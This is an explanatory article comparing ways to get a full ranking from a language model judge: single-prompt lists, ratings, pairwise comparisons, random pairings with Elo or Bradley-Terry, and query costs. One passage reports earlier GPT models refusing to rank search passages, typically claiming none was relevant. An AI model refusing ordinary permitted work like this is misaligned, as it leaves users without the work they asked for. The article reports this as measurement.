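# Getting a Full Ranking from a Language Model: Ratings, Pairwise Comparisons and Random Pairings Compared

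## Ranking items a language model cannot read all at once

Ranking with a language model means having the model order a set of items by some criterion, such as search results by relevance, essays by quality, patients by urgency, or other models' answers by helpfulness. Search engineers use it to reorder the passages found by a fast keyword search. *Access Paths for Efficient Ordering with Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as a database operation that sorts rows by a property that isn't stored in any column.

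Suppose a school wants to rank 100 essays from best to worst. Each essay is an *item*, and the language model that reads the essays is the *judge*. To check how good the judge's ranking is, the school needs a *reference ranking* to compare it with. The reference ranking usually comes from people, for example by averaging several teachers' marks. Teachers disagree with one another, so the reference ranking also has errors.

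The obvious method is to paste all 100 essays into one prompt and ask the model to rank them. The problem is the list it returns. The essays themselves are now rarely too long for the prompt. At 500 words each they come to 50,000 words, and GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, accepts 400,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

### Measuring how good an order is

Suppose the reference order of four essays is A, B, C, D, and the judge returns B, A, C, D. *Kendall's coefficient* is the number of pairs on which the two orders agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. The judge agrees with the reference on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. *Spearman's coefficient* is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the number of places by which an item is out and n is the number of items. A and B are each one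 place out, which gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Both coefficients measure *rank correlation* and run from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one.

Search research mostly uses a different score, *NDCG@10* (normalised discounted cumulative gain at ten), which starts from a relevance grade for each item. An item in place r contributes its grade divided by log₂(r + 1), so the same item contributes less the lower it is ranked. The score is the sum of the contributions from the first ten places, divided by the largest sum that any order could have given. Some versions replace the grade with 2^grade − 1. The result lies between 0 and 1, though many papers multiply it by 100. With grades of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for A, B, C and D, three possible answers from the judge compare as follows.

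| Judge's order | Spearman | Kendall | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| A, B, D, C | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| D, A, B, C | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

Rank correlation penalizes swapping the two best essays as much as swapping the two worst, while NDCG penalizes mistakes near the top more. On a list of 100, the cut-off matters even more, because NDCG@10 ignores the order of everything below tenth place. A judge could get a perfect score with places 11 to 100 in random order. That is acceptable for a search engine, since few people read past the first page, but not for a school that must rank every pupil. Much of the evidence on ranking with language models comes from search, and it shows how well a method finds a good top ten, which is easier than producing a full ranking.

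The correlation coefficients measure *accuracy* when they compare the judge's order with the reference, and *consistency* when they compare two orders that the same judge gives for the same items in different arrangements. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) applies Kendall's and Spearman's coefficients in this way to lists of film and book recommendations. Dependable accuracy requires consistency, because a judge whose order changes a great deal from one arrangement to the next cannot be close to the reference every time. Consistency does not guarantee accuracy, since a judge that sorted essays strictly by length would be perfectly consistent and could still be badly wrong. Anyone can check consistency without a reference ranking.

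One common cause of inconsistency is *position bias*, a judge's tendency to favour an item because of where it appears in the prompt. A judge comparing two essays may favour whichever comes first. In a long list, it may favour items near the beginning or the end, or produce a ranking close to the order in which the items were listed.

### One prompt for the whole list

The usual way to rank a whole list in one prompt is to number the items and ask the model to return their numbers, best first, such as 4 > 2 > 1. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2023) tried this on search passages in *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?*, using the GPT models of the time. Those models could not take 100 passages at once, so the researchers used a *sliding window*. The model ordered the bottom 20 passages, then the window moved up ten places and the model ordered the 20 passages now in it, and so on to the top. Each window's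 best ten passages were carried into the next.

Language models had problems even when ranking 20 passages at a time. *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (Qin, Jagerman and colleagues, 2023) identifies four kinds of failure in that work: the model omits items, repeats items, refuses to rank, or ranks the same items differently when their input order or context changes. Sun and colleagues had counted the failures over 97 queries. The oldest model, text-davinci-003, left out 280 passages. GPT-3.5 left out 153, repeated 14 and refused seven times. GPT-4 left out only one but refused 11 times, typically on the ground that no passage was relevant to the query. Qin and colleagues gave the same prompt to FLAN-UL2, an open model with 20 billion parameters, and got very few usable answers. It often returned only one or two numbers, or listed the passage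 numbers in their original order.

The results depended heavily on input order. GPT-3.5 scored an NDCG@10 of 65.8 when the passages started in keyword-search order and 25.2 when they started in random order. The keyword-search order scored 50.6 without a language model. The gap between the two GPT-3.5 scores arose partly because the researchers' software put any passages the model left out back at the end in their original order, so omissions lowered the score less when the starting order was good.

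Ranking a whole list is also harder than comparing a pair. Two items have two possible orders, while 20 items have more than two quintillion, and the model must write out its ranking one number at a time while keeping track of which items it has already placed. Position bias is harder to remove too, because no one can test every order of a long list. With a pair, one can ask again with the items swapped and check whether the answer changes, as Qin and colleagues routinely do.

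Some ranking failures have nothing to do with judgement. *SortBench* (Herbold, 2025) had seven models sort lists of 2 to 256 numbers or words, which have only one correct order, and scored order and contents separately. On the basic tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.998 out of 1 for order but 0.912 for contents, because it dropped items or added new ones. Llama 3.1 scored 0.989 and 0.709. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 0.997 and 0.970, though its contents score also fell on the longer lists. Newer models have replaced all seven, but the results separate the skill of judging which essay is better from that of returning every essay exactly once, and ranking 100 essays would test both at once.

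### What longer contexts changed

A model that can read 100 passages at once doesn't need a sliding window, but it may still rank better with one. *Sliding Windows Are Not the End* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared ranking 100 passages in a single prompt with ranking them in windows of 20. Averaged over eight search datasets, the sliding window scored higher for both the small open model Mistral 7B (45.2 against 40.1) and GPT-4o (53.1 against 50.8). After the researchers trained Mistral 7B to rank using lists made with GPT-4o-mini, the single prompt scored higher, at 52.6 against 50.5.

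By 2026 the gap had nearly closed for at least one commercial model without any such training. *長文脈LLMによるゼロショット文書ランキングにおけるランキング手法とモデル規模が有効性・効率性に与える影響* (沖本, 中野 and 官上, 2026), a study from the Japanese internet company LINE Yahoo, gave eleven models the 100 best keyword matches for each query in a standard search test, in a new random order each time. Gemini 3 Flash scored 74.9 with the whole list in one prompt and 75.0 with sliding windows, and the single prompt took 5.5 seconds per query against 28.8. Windows scored higher on every model, by 0.1 to 3.3 points on the five commercial models and by 5 to 27 on the six whose parameters anyone can download.

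The same study also had the model read all 100 passages in one prompt and grade each from 0 to 5 instead of writing out an order. Software then sorted the passages by grade. (Some papers call this "pointwise", but it differs from rating each item in its own prompt.) Five of the six open-weight models did better with grades. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 46.4 to 56.9, and its written orders explain the gain. In one of them, the model counted down through the passage numbers and then repeated the number 1 over and over. For the commercial models, writing out the order was always faster because it takes fewer tokens, and it scored higher for three of the five. 沖本 and colleagues suspect that a six-step scale produces too many ties between passages that a strong model could have told apart.

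The scores of Qwen2.5-7B's written orders fell steadily as the lists grew, from 60.4 with 20 passages to 46.4 with 100. *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit with a simpler task, picking the best passage from a group. On three open-weight models, quality held level as the group grew from 3 passages to 20, and dropped at 50 and 100. In *JointRank*, Dedov (2025) put 1,000 shuffled passages into one prompt for GPT-4.1 mini and got a score of 57.7. The same model scored 70.9 in less than half the time when it ranked overlapping blocks of 100 separately and an algorithm merged the results.

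Input order also still mattered. Li and colleagues had models look at all the remaining passages, name the best and the worst, and repeat until the list was complete. Five runs on identical input gave identical scores to four decimal places, but shuffling or reversing the passages lowered NDCG@10 on all three models, by as much as 0.13 on the 0-to-1 scale. A test of consistency therefore has to reorder the items, not just repeat the same prompt. Merging a normal run with a shuffled one improved the top ten on every model.

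More thorough fixes change how the model processes the prompt. *One Pass, Any Order* describes a system that restricts which parts of the prompt the model can relate to one another, so that an item's score hardly depends on its position. This made two small models almost perfectly consistent, but people who can only send prompts to a commercial service cannot use it. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) reports that a partial fix, evening out how often each input position reaches the top of the list, is not enough to make the rankings stable.

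In *Deal With It* (November 2026), Clavié, Shandilya and colleagues assume that models cannot reliably rank hundreds of documents in one call, so they use groups of 20. They split 100 passages into five groups, have the model rank each group, and send the top four from each to a final call. With Gemini 3 Flash, this scores 57.6 against 57.9 for the sliding window, using six calls instead of nine. The method suits a top ten, but 80 passages drop out after the model has ranked them once, and their final places depend on their rank within one group and on the original search order.

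The newest models have had a similarly narrow test. *Re³Rank* (2026) tested GPT-6.1-sol and GPT-6-luna with a whole-list prompt, but had them pick only the ten most useful passages and left the others in their starting order. Its scores therefore don't show whether those models could order 100 essays from first to last. The closest evidence for a complete ranking is a small comparison by Li and colleagues on three open-weight models, with NDCG counted over all 100 places. One call scored 0.552, and 50 calls with best-and-worst picks scored 0.565 but used about 27 times the tokens. Even this version of NDCG, though, gives little weight to the lower places. A strong model may well now produce a serviceable order of 100 essays from one long prompt. The school would still have to check that every essay appears once, then shuffle the essays and ask again to see how much of the order holds.

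### Smaller questions for the judge

Three procedures avoid the long list by showing the judge one or two items at a time. In *pointwise rating*, the judge scores each item alone, and the items are sorted by score. In *all-pairs comparison*, the judge sees every possible pair, once or in both orders, and picks the better item. In *random pairing*, the items are paired at random in each round, and the judge compares each pair once. There are few enough rounds that each item is compared with only a small fraction of the others.

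None of the three methods can lose an essay, because ordinary software keeps the list and the judge never has to write it out. Each has a different weakness. Pointwise rating avoids position bias because each prompt contains only one essay, but a 7 must represent the same quality in the hundredth call as in the first. Pairwise comparison needs no scale, but it brings back position bias, which can be exposed by swapping the two essays and asking again. Random pairing skips most pairs, so software has to infer how those essays compare from their results against others.

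## How each procedure turns answers into ranks

As an example for each procedure, suppose the judge has to rank six essays whose true order, from best to worst, is A to F. The judge usually picks the better essay but sometimes makes a mistake. Software then computes the ranks from the judge's answers, and different methods can produce different orders from the same answers.

### Rating each essay alone

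In pointwise rating, the prompt contains one essay, a description of what makes an essay good, and a scale. Some prompts add a few sample essays with their ratings.

Suppose the judge gives A and B an 8, gives C, D and E a 7, and gives F a 3. These ratings never put a worse essay above a better one, but they only sort the essays into three groups, leaving four of the 15 pairs undecided. Statisticians usually give tied items the average of the places they occupy, so A and B would each take place 1.5 and C, D and E would each take place 4. A school that needs a strict order has to break the ties, and breaking them at random gives the right order only one time in twelve.

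A short scale makes ties unavoidable on a long list. If a judge spread 100 essays as evenly as possible over nine values, 506 of the 4,950 pairs would still tie. Real judges spread their ratings much less evenly. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had models rate political texts from 1 to 9. Llama-3.3-70B gave most of the campaign advertisements a 1 or an 8 for negativity.

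A finer scale prevents fewer ties than one would expect, because models favour certain numbers, often multiples of 5 or 10. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a GPT-5 judge scoring from 0 to 100 used only about 20 different values. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) counted ties in pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared. GPT-4o gave both answers the same score in 17% of pairs on a nine-point scale and in 20% on a 99-point scale. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the finer scale cut ties from 35% to 24%.

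### Using the probabilities behind the number

The number in the reply leaves out most of what the model computed. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software running the model then takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. A reply of 8 doesn't show whether 9 was almost as likely or out of the question. *Probability-weighted rating* averages all the values on the scale:

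rating = Σ k · P(k) / Σ P(k)

Here k runs over the values on the scale, and P(k) is the probability that the judge's next token is k. Dividing by the sum of the P(k) corrects for any probability that falls on tokens outside the scale, such as words or punctuation marks. Licht and colleagues kept their scale to single digits because some models split a two-digit number into two tokens, so the number has no single next-token probability.

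Suppose the judge gives essay A a 30% probability of a 9, 60% of an 8 and 10% of a 7, for a weighted rating of 8.2. For essay B the probabilities of 9 and 7 are swapped, so the weighted rating is 7.8. The most probable number is 8 for both essays, but weighted ratings place A above B, and they almost never produce exact ties.

Weighting can also reverse an order. If the judge gave B an 8 with a probability of 50%, a 6 with 30% and a 5 with 20%, B's weighted rating would be 6.8. B would then rank below an essay the judge rated 7 with near certainty, even though B's most likely rating is 8. A later section covers experiments with human ratings that show how often such changes improve the order.

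Weighting helps only if the judge spreads its probability over several numbers. In the tests by Licht and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B put so much of its probability on single numbers that its weighted ratings for the advertisements bunched almost as tightly as the plain ones. The order within each bunch then depends on very small differences in probability.

The spread also narrows when the judge writes an explanation first, because the rating then mostly follows from the explanation. Wang and colleagues found that the standard deviation of GPT-4o's ratings was about 10% of the scale's length when the model answered at once and about 4% when it wrote a short explanation first. Models that always reason before answering probably behave the same way, so their weighted ratings would be close to their plain ones.

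The user also needs the probabilities, and many commercial services return few or none. OpenAI's service returned the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o. When Licht and colleagues used it, at least one number on their scale was missing from those 20 for more than 90% of texts. The missing numbers are unlikely answers, so leaving them out usually shifts the average only a little. A school that gets no probabilities can ask for the same rating several times and average the replies, at several times the cost.

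The scale can be as short as yes or no. In the version Qin and colleagues describe for search, the judge says whether a passage is relevant, and the passage scores 1 + P(Yes) for a yes and 1 − P(No) for a no. A yes with probability 0.9 scores 1.9, and a no with probability 0.9 scores 0.1. Every yes therefore ranks above every no, and the judge's confidence determines the order within each group.

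A probability of 0.9 must then mean the same thing in every prompt, just as a rating of 7 must. Statisticians call this calibration, and Qin and colleagues point out that models rarely achieve it.

### Comparing every pair

In all-pairs comparison, software with access to token probabilities can turn each answer into a number. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Manakul and Gales, 2023) divides the probability of the words naming the first text by the summed probabilities of the words naming either text. A result above 0.5 means the first text wins. Without probabilities, the software can ask the same question several times and use the share of replies that favour the first text.

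Qin and colleagues, who ask about each pair in both orders, give a text one point if the judge prefers it both times. If the two answers conflict, each text gets half a point. An item's *win count* is its total over all opponents:

win count of i = (number of opponents i beats in both orders) + ½ × (number of opponents with conflicting answers)

Liusie and colleagues instead treat the two orders as separate comparisons and divide each item's wins by its number of comparisons. When the judge compares every pair in both orders, this *win ratio* gives the same ranking as the points, because every item has the same number of comparisons and twice as many wins as points. A consistent winner earns two wins instead of one point, and conflicting answers earn each item one win instead of half a point.

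Now suppose the judge gets 14 of the 15 pairs of essays right but prefers C to A, whichever it sees first. A beats B, D, E and F. B beats C, D, E and F. C beats A, D, E and F. These three essays tie for first with 4 wins each, while D has 2 wins, E has 1 and F has 0.

The tie comes from a *cycle*. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so any order of the three contradicts at least one answer. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, call this a circular triad, the smallest possible unit of inconsistency. Without a cycle, the six win counts would be 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so when every pair has a clear answer, a tie always means that the answers contain a cycle. Head-to-head results cannot break this tie, since each of the three essays beat one of the others and lost to the other.

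Qin and colleagues break ties using the order in which the items arrived. This makes sense for a search engine, where a keyword search has already put likely matches near the top. Essays usually arrive in an arbitrary order, such as by pupils' names, so using that order would be no better than breaking ties at random.

Asking in both orders would have helped if the judge had picked whichever of A and C came first. The two answers would then conflict, A and C would get half a point each, and the top win counts would be 4.5 for A, 4 for B and 3.5 for C, which is the right order.

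The effect of a mistake also depends on which pair the judge gets wrong. If the judge had wrongly preferred B to A, B would have 5 wins and A 4, so the two would swap places, with no tie or cycle to reveal the mistake. A much worse mistake, preferring F to A, would leave A and B tied on 4 and E and F tied on 1. When every pair is compared, one wrong answer cannot change the ranking much, because it moves only two essays' scores, by one point each.

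When the judge's answers for the two orders of a pair conflict, the software can settle each answer separately or average the two probabilities first. Suppose the judge gives C a 90% chance of being better when C comes first, and a 40% chance when A comes first. Settling the answers separately gives each essay one win, so they share the point, while averaging gives C 65% and the full point. Averaging produces fewer ties, but an essay can then win a full point with an average of 51%. Licht and colleagues average the probabilities, and Wang and colleagues test both methods.

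Liusie and colleagues also correct position bias without swapping the texts. If the judge chooses the first text in 70% of comparisons, they raise the threshold for choosing it above 0.5 until half of the decisions go to each position. This assumes the bias is equally strong for every pair, which may not be true, but it can be applied when the judge sees each pair only once.

### Comparing random pairs over several rounds

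In random pairing, the software updates the scores after each round and then draws the pairs for the next. If the number of essays is odd, one is left unpaired in each round.

Yoon, Bulovic and Miller (2025) use this procedure in *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs* to rank sentences by how grammatical they are and clinical claims by how likely a study is to support them. They also try non-random schedules. Their random draw allows the same two items to meet again in a later round.

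The prompts always ask for a winner. If both claims in a pair look true, Yoon and colleagues tell the judge to pick the one it is more confident about. The judge sees each pair in only one order, so position bias does not cancel within a pair. Each item should come first about half the time over many rounds, but this balance is not reliable over three.

Suppose the draw for the six essays is A–D, B–E and C–F in round one, A–F, B–C and D–E in round two, and A–C, B–F and D–E in round three. The judge answers as before, so its only mistake is preferring C to A. D and E meet twice, so the nine comparisons cover only eight of the 15 pairs.

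Counting wins is the simplest way to rank the essays. B has 3 wins; A, C and D have 2 each; and E and F have none. Every essay played three times, so win ratios would give the same order. Three rounds allow only four possible win counts, so ties are unavoidable, and the order also depends on the random pairings. Even a perfect judge would have given D two wins and C only one, because D met the weak essay E twice while C faced both A and B.

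### Elo ratings

An *Elo rating* tries to allow for the strength of the opponents. Chess players use the system, which gives each player a number that rises after a win and falls after a loss. Before a comparison between items i and j, with ratings R_i and R_j, the expected result for i is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

After the comparison, the software updates the rating:

new R_i = R_i + K × (S − E)

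S is 1 if i won, 0 if it lost and ½ for a tie. The other item's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The constant K sets how far one result can move a rating. Yoon and colleagues use 32, the usual value in chess for players who have played few games. With K = 32, a win over an equally rated item adds 16 points. A win over an item rated 400 points lower adds only about 3 points, and a loss to it subtracts about 29.

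All six essays start at 1000 here. The table shows each result and the rating after it.

| Essay | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | beats D: 1016 | beats F: 1031 | loses to C: 1013 | 2 |
| B | beats E: 1016 | beats C: 1032 | beats F: 1045 | 3 |
| C | beats F: 1016 | loses to B: 1000 | beats A: 1017 | 2 |
| D | loses to A: 984 | beats E: 1000 | beats E: 1015 | 2 |
| E | loses to B: 984 | loses to D: 968 | loses to D: 953 | 0 |
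| F | loses to C: 984 | loses to A: 969 | loses to B: 956 | 0 |

The final order is B, C, D, A, F, E, which puts A, the best essay, fourth. The judge's mistake is only part of the reason. D finishes 1.4 points ahead of A, even though A beat D head-to-head and both of D's wins came against E, one of the weakest essays.

After three rounds, Elo is little more than a win count with small adjustments, because the ratings have not had time to spread out. With ratings still close to 1000, the expected score is close to ½ in every comparison, so a win adds about 16 points and a loss subtracts about 16, whoever the opponent is. If every change were exactly 16 points, three wins would give 1048 points, two wins and a loss 1016, and three losses 952. The real ratings are all within 5 points of those figures. For example, D gained 16 points for its first win over E and 14.5 for its second, because by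 then E's rating was only slightly below D's.

Those small adjustments decide the order of A, C and D, and they depend on when each result came. D lost in round one, when all the ratings were equal, and its rating fell by 16 points. A lost in round three, after two wins had raised its rating, and its rating fell by 17.4. If the same three rounds had run in reverse order, with the same answers from the judge, the ratings would have been B 1045, A 1017, C 1015, D 1013, E 956 and F 953. A would have finished second, and every pair except A and B would have been in the right order. Over the six possible orders of the three rounds, A finishes second three times (once level with C), third once and fourth twice.

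One remedy is to replay the results in many orders and average the ratings. *Elo Uncovered* (2023) does this with 1,000 results between two models, using up to 10,000 shuffled orders and resetting both ratings to 1400 before each replay. In the essay example, averaging over the six possible orders gives the ranking B, C, A, D, F, E. This puts A ahead of D but cannot correct the judge's mistake about C.

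Starting ratings can also affect the ranking. Yoon and colleagues give items random starting ratings around 1000, which makes exact ties unlikely. After three rounds, though, a 2-point starting advantage would be enough to reverse the order of A and D. This effect shrinks with more rounds.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The *Bradley-Terry model* uses all the results at once, so their order cannot matter. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) adds it to Elo for this reason. Ernst Zermelo described the model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry brought it back in 1952. It gives each item i a positive strength π_i and assumes that

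P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

An item with twice the strength of its opponent wins two times in three. If θ is the natural logarithm of π, the chance of winning depends only on the difference θ_i − θ_j and follows the same curve as Elo. One unit of θ equals 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) uses this conversion to report fitted strengths on the Elo scale, with a midpoint of 1500 that is arbitrary because only differences between ratings have meaning.

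Elo and Bradley-Terry therefore differ in how they reach their numbers. Fitting Bradley-Terry means finding the strengths that make the observed results most probable, by maximizing the sum of log P(winner beats loser) over all comparisons. An Elo update is one small step in that search. The slope of log P(i beats j) with respect to θ_i is 1 − P(i beats j), the actual result minus the expected one, and Elo multiplies this difference by K. In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe Elo as an online version of the same calculation. Elo takes one step per result and doesn't revisit earlier results, while a full fit keeps revising all the strengths until no change improves the fit.

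At the best fit, every item's actual number of wins equals its expected number under the model. B won all three of its comparisons, but the model gives each win a probability below 1, so the three probabilities always add up to less than 3. Raising B's strength brings the sum closer to 3, but no finite strength reaches it, so the plain fit has no finite solution. E and F each won none of their three comparisons, so their best strength is zero.

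This problem can remain even when every item has lost at least once. Fang and colleagues cite the exact condition for avoiding it, which Lester Ford proved in 1957. However the items are split into two groups, each group must contain at least one item that beat an item in the other. The nine results from the random rounds fail this test in several ways. The 15 answers from the all-pairs example also fail it because D, E and F never beat A, B or C, even though A, B and C each lost once.

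A more accurate judge makes the condition more likely to fail. If a judge never contradicted the true order, the top item would never lose, and the condition would fail however many comparisons the school ran. Undefeated items are also common when there are few rounds. With a perfect judge, an essay better than 90% of the others beats a random opponent nine times in ten. Averaged over all positions in the ranking, an essay's chance of winning all r of its comparisons is about 1/(r + 1). Among 100 essays, about 25 would be undefeated after three rounds and about nine after ten, and similar numbers would have no wins.

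Software does not always warn the user that an undefeated item has infinite strength. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, notes that Zermelo's original method needs infinitely many steps to reach that value. A program that stops after a fixed number of steps reports a large number instead, and its size depends on when the program stopped. The order of two undefeated essays that were never compared with each other could therefore be meaningless.

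The usual fix is a mild *prior*, an assumption about the strengths made before seeing any results. Newman assumes that an item's chance of beating an average item is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. This is the same as adding two imaginary comparisons for every item, one win and one loss against an opponent of strength 1. B now has four wins and one loss, so its strength is finite. E now has one win, so its strength is above zero. Every item has beaten and lost to the same imaginary opponent, so Ford's condition always holds.

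Newman's method then repeats one update until the strengths settle:

new π_i = [1/(π_i + 1) + Σ w_ij π_j/(π_i + π_j)] / [1/(π_i + 1) + Σ w_ji/(π_i + π_j)]

Here w_ij is the number of times i beat j, and the sums run over all the other items. If every essay starts at strength 1 and the software updates them all together, the first step gives strengths of 4 for B, 1.5 for A, C and D, and 0.25 for E and F. This gives the same order as the win count. Later steps take the opponents' strengths into account, and the strengths settle at the values in the last column below.

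| Essay | Win count | Elo | Elo, rounds reversed | Bradley-Terry with prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1013 | 1017 | 1.43 |
| B | 3 | 1045 | 1045 | 3.27 |
| C | 2 | 1017 | 1015 | 1.75 |
| D | 2 | 1015 | 1013 | 1.05 |
| E | 0 | 953 | 956 | 0.30 |
| F | 0 | 956 | 953 | 0.36 |

The fitted order is B, C, A, D, F, E. D ranks below A because beating E twice is weak evidence when E itself is weak. F and E both lost every time, but F ranks higher because it lost to the three best essays, while E lost to D twice. An essay's strength is also its odds of beating an average essay, so B would beat one about three times for every loss.

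The fit also estimates win probabilities for pairs that never met. It gives B a 70% chance of beating A, which is wrong but reasonable, since B won every time and A lost to C. The fit puts 12 of the 15 pairs in the right order. Elo gets 11 right with the rounds as drawn and 14 with the rounds reversed, but it does better when they are reversed only because that order happens to help.

The weight of the prior can be chosen. Two imaginary comparisons pull all the strengths heavily towards 1 when there are only three real ones, but hardly matter when there are 30. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* also keeps every strength finite, but does so by subtracting a small penalty, 0.01 times the sum of the squared θ values, from the quantity that the fit maximizes. Speed is rarely a concern with either approach. On simulated data with 1,000 items and 50,000 comparisons, Newman's update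 with the prior needed about 185 passes through the items, compared with 1,560 for the older method.

In both Elo and Bradley-Terry, most software counts a tie as half a win for each item. It can do the same when the language model gives conflicting answers after the two items are swapped. Newman also describes a fuller model, which Roger Davidson proposed in 1970. It gives a tie its own probability, which is highest when the two items are equally strong, and estimates from the data how common ties are overall.

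The model's main limitation is that it allows for upsets but not for true cycles. In the all-pairs example, A, B and C beat one another in a circle. A fit with a prior gives all three the same strength, and so a 50% chance in each of their meetings. But a language model may well give the same three answers every time, and no set of strengths can represent that. Fang and colleagues make the same point about rock-paper-scissors.

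Bradley-Terry also ranks items exactly as the win count does, with the same ties, when the judge has compared every pair equally often. All the items then have the same opponents, so a stronger item always has more expected wins. The fit makes each item's expected wins match its actual wins, so the two rankings agree. They can differ only when items have faced different opponents, as they do in random pairing.

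## How many queries each procedure needs

Rating n essays takes n calls, one per essay. All-pairs comparison takes n(n − 1)/2 calls, because each essay is compared with n − 1 others and n(n − 1) counts every pair twice. Querying each pair in both orders takes n(n − 1) calls. One round of random pairing takes n/2 calls, so R rounds take Rn/2.

| Procedure | Calls for 10 essays | Calls for 100 | Calls for 1,000 | Essays read, list of 100 |
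|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, once each | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Random pairing, ten rounds | 50 | 500 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Sorting, theoretical minimum | 22 | 525 | 8,530 | 1,050 |
| All pairs, one order | 45 | 4,950 | 499,500 | 9,900 |
| All pairs, both orders | 90 | 9,900 | 999,000 | 19,800 |

When a list grows tenfold, rating it or pairing it at random for a fixed number of rounds takes ten times as many calls, while comparing every pair takes about a hundred times as many. Random pairing loses this advantage on short lists. Ten random rounds on ten essays take 50 calls, five more than comparing every pair. The two methods take the same number of calls at n − 1 rounds, where n is the number of items, but random pairing that allows rematches still covers fewer pairs. Nine random rounds on ten essays take 45 calls and cover only about 29 of the 45 pairs on average, so a school with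 ten essays should compare every pair.

Counting calls understates how much text the model reads in comparisons, because each comparison prompt contains two essays. In one random round, the model reads every essay once, as it does in one pass of rating. A fair comparison therefore sets ten random rounds against the average of ten ratings per essay. *TourRank* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which describes a tournament method for search results, also counts documents read: N for rating and N² − N for all pairs in one order. At 500 words per essay, rating 100 essays takes 50,000 words of input, ten random rounds take 500,000, and comparing all pairs in both orders takes 9.9 million. The number of calls still matters, because every prompt repeats the instructions and a model that reasons before answering writes out its reasoning each time.

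Waiting time depends on how many calls can run at once. Ratings don't depend on each other, and neither do the comparisons in an all-pairs design, so in principle software can send all the calls together. The same is true of random pairing if the software draws all the rounds in advance. In practice, commercial services limit the rate of requests. At 30 requests a second, the limit in Chen and colleagues' tests, software needs about 3 seconds to send 100 rating requests, 17 seconds for ten random rounds, and five and a half minutes for all pairs in both orders.

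### The minimum for sorting

If the judge is reliable, there is no need to compare every pair. If A beats B and B beats C, for example, A should also beat C. Sorting algorithms use this to skip comparisons. One of the simplest, binary insertion, adds essays to the ranking one at a time. It compares each new essay with the middle one of those already ranked, then with the middle one of the better or worse half, and so on until only one place is left. Ranking 100 essays this way takes at most 573 comparisons.

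No method can do much better. There are n! possible orders of n essays, and each comparison has only two possible answers, one of which leaves at least half of the remaining orders possible. In the worst case, the software therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons to find the order, which is roughly n log₂ n − 1.44n for long lists. In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) similarly argue that each answer provides one bit of information and that specifying an order takes about n log n bits.

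Ten random rounds on 100 essays produce 500 answers, fewer than the minimum of 525, so even a perfect judge's answers would not always determine the full order, whichever pairs were drawn. The minimum does not apply to ratings, because a rating has more than two possible values.

Sorting needs fewer calls because it uses earlier answers to choose each pair, but it has to wait for those answers. How long it waits depends on the algorithm. Quicksort picks one essay as a pivot, compares all the others with it, and repeats the process within the better and worse groups. On 100 essays in random order, it needs about 650 comparisons on average, but all the comparisons with one pivot can run in parallel. In heapsort, each comparison depends on the previous answer.

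Wisznia, Bolaños and colleagues (2025), in *Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?*, compared sorting algorithms for picking the ten best of 100 search results with small open models. They counted each batch of prompts as one call, because a graphics processor can handle several prompts at once. When each comparison ran alone, heapsort needed the fewest calls, but with batches of two, quicksort needed about 44% fewer than heapsort. Bubble sort moves up the list swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, so it compares many pairs more than once. Storing the answers cut its calls by 46%. Batching saves only time. A school that pays by the word saves no money by switching to quicksort, because it still pays for every comparison in the batch.

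A sort can stop early if only the top ten items are needed. Qin and colleagues make ten bubble-sort passes from the bottom of the list to the top, and each pass moves the best remaining item into place. For 100 items, this takes 945 comparisons, or 1,890 queries if each pair is presented in both orders, and leaves the other 90 items only partly sorted.

### Why sorting needs answers without cycles

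Sorting infers the results of comparisons it skips, and some of these inferences are wrong when the judge's preferences form a cycle. Suppose the judge says that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The software adds essays one at a time and compares each new essay with the lowest one on the list first. If they arrive in the order A, B, C, then B loses to A and C loses to B, so the ranking is A, B, C. The contradiction goes undetected because the software stops after these two comparisons and never compares C with A. The same happens if the essays arrive in the order B, C, A or C, A, B. In each case the ranking matches the arrival order, so any of the three essays can come first.

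All-pairs comparison would have shown the cycle as a three-way tie. Random pairing reveals few cycles, because all three comparisons have to be in the sample. Pokharel and colleagues note that if each pair is sampled with probability p, all three pairs in a group of three are sampled with probability p³, so sampling a tenth of the pairs covers about one group in a thousand.

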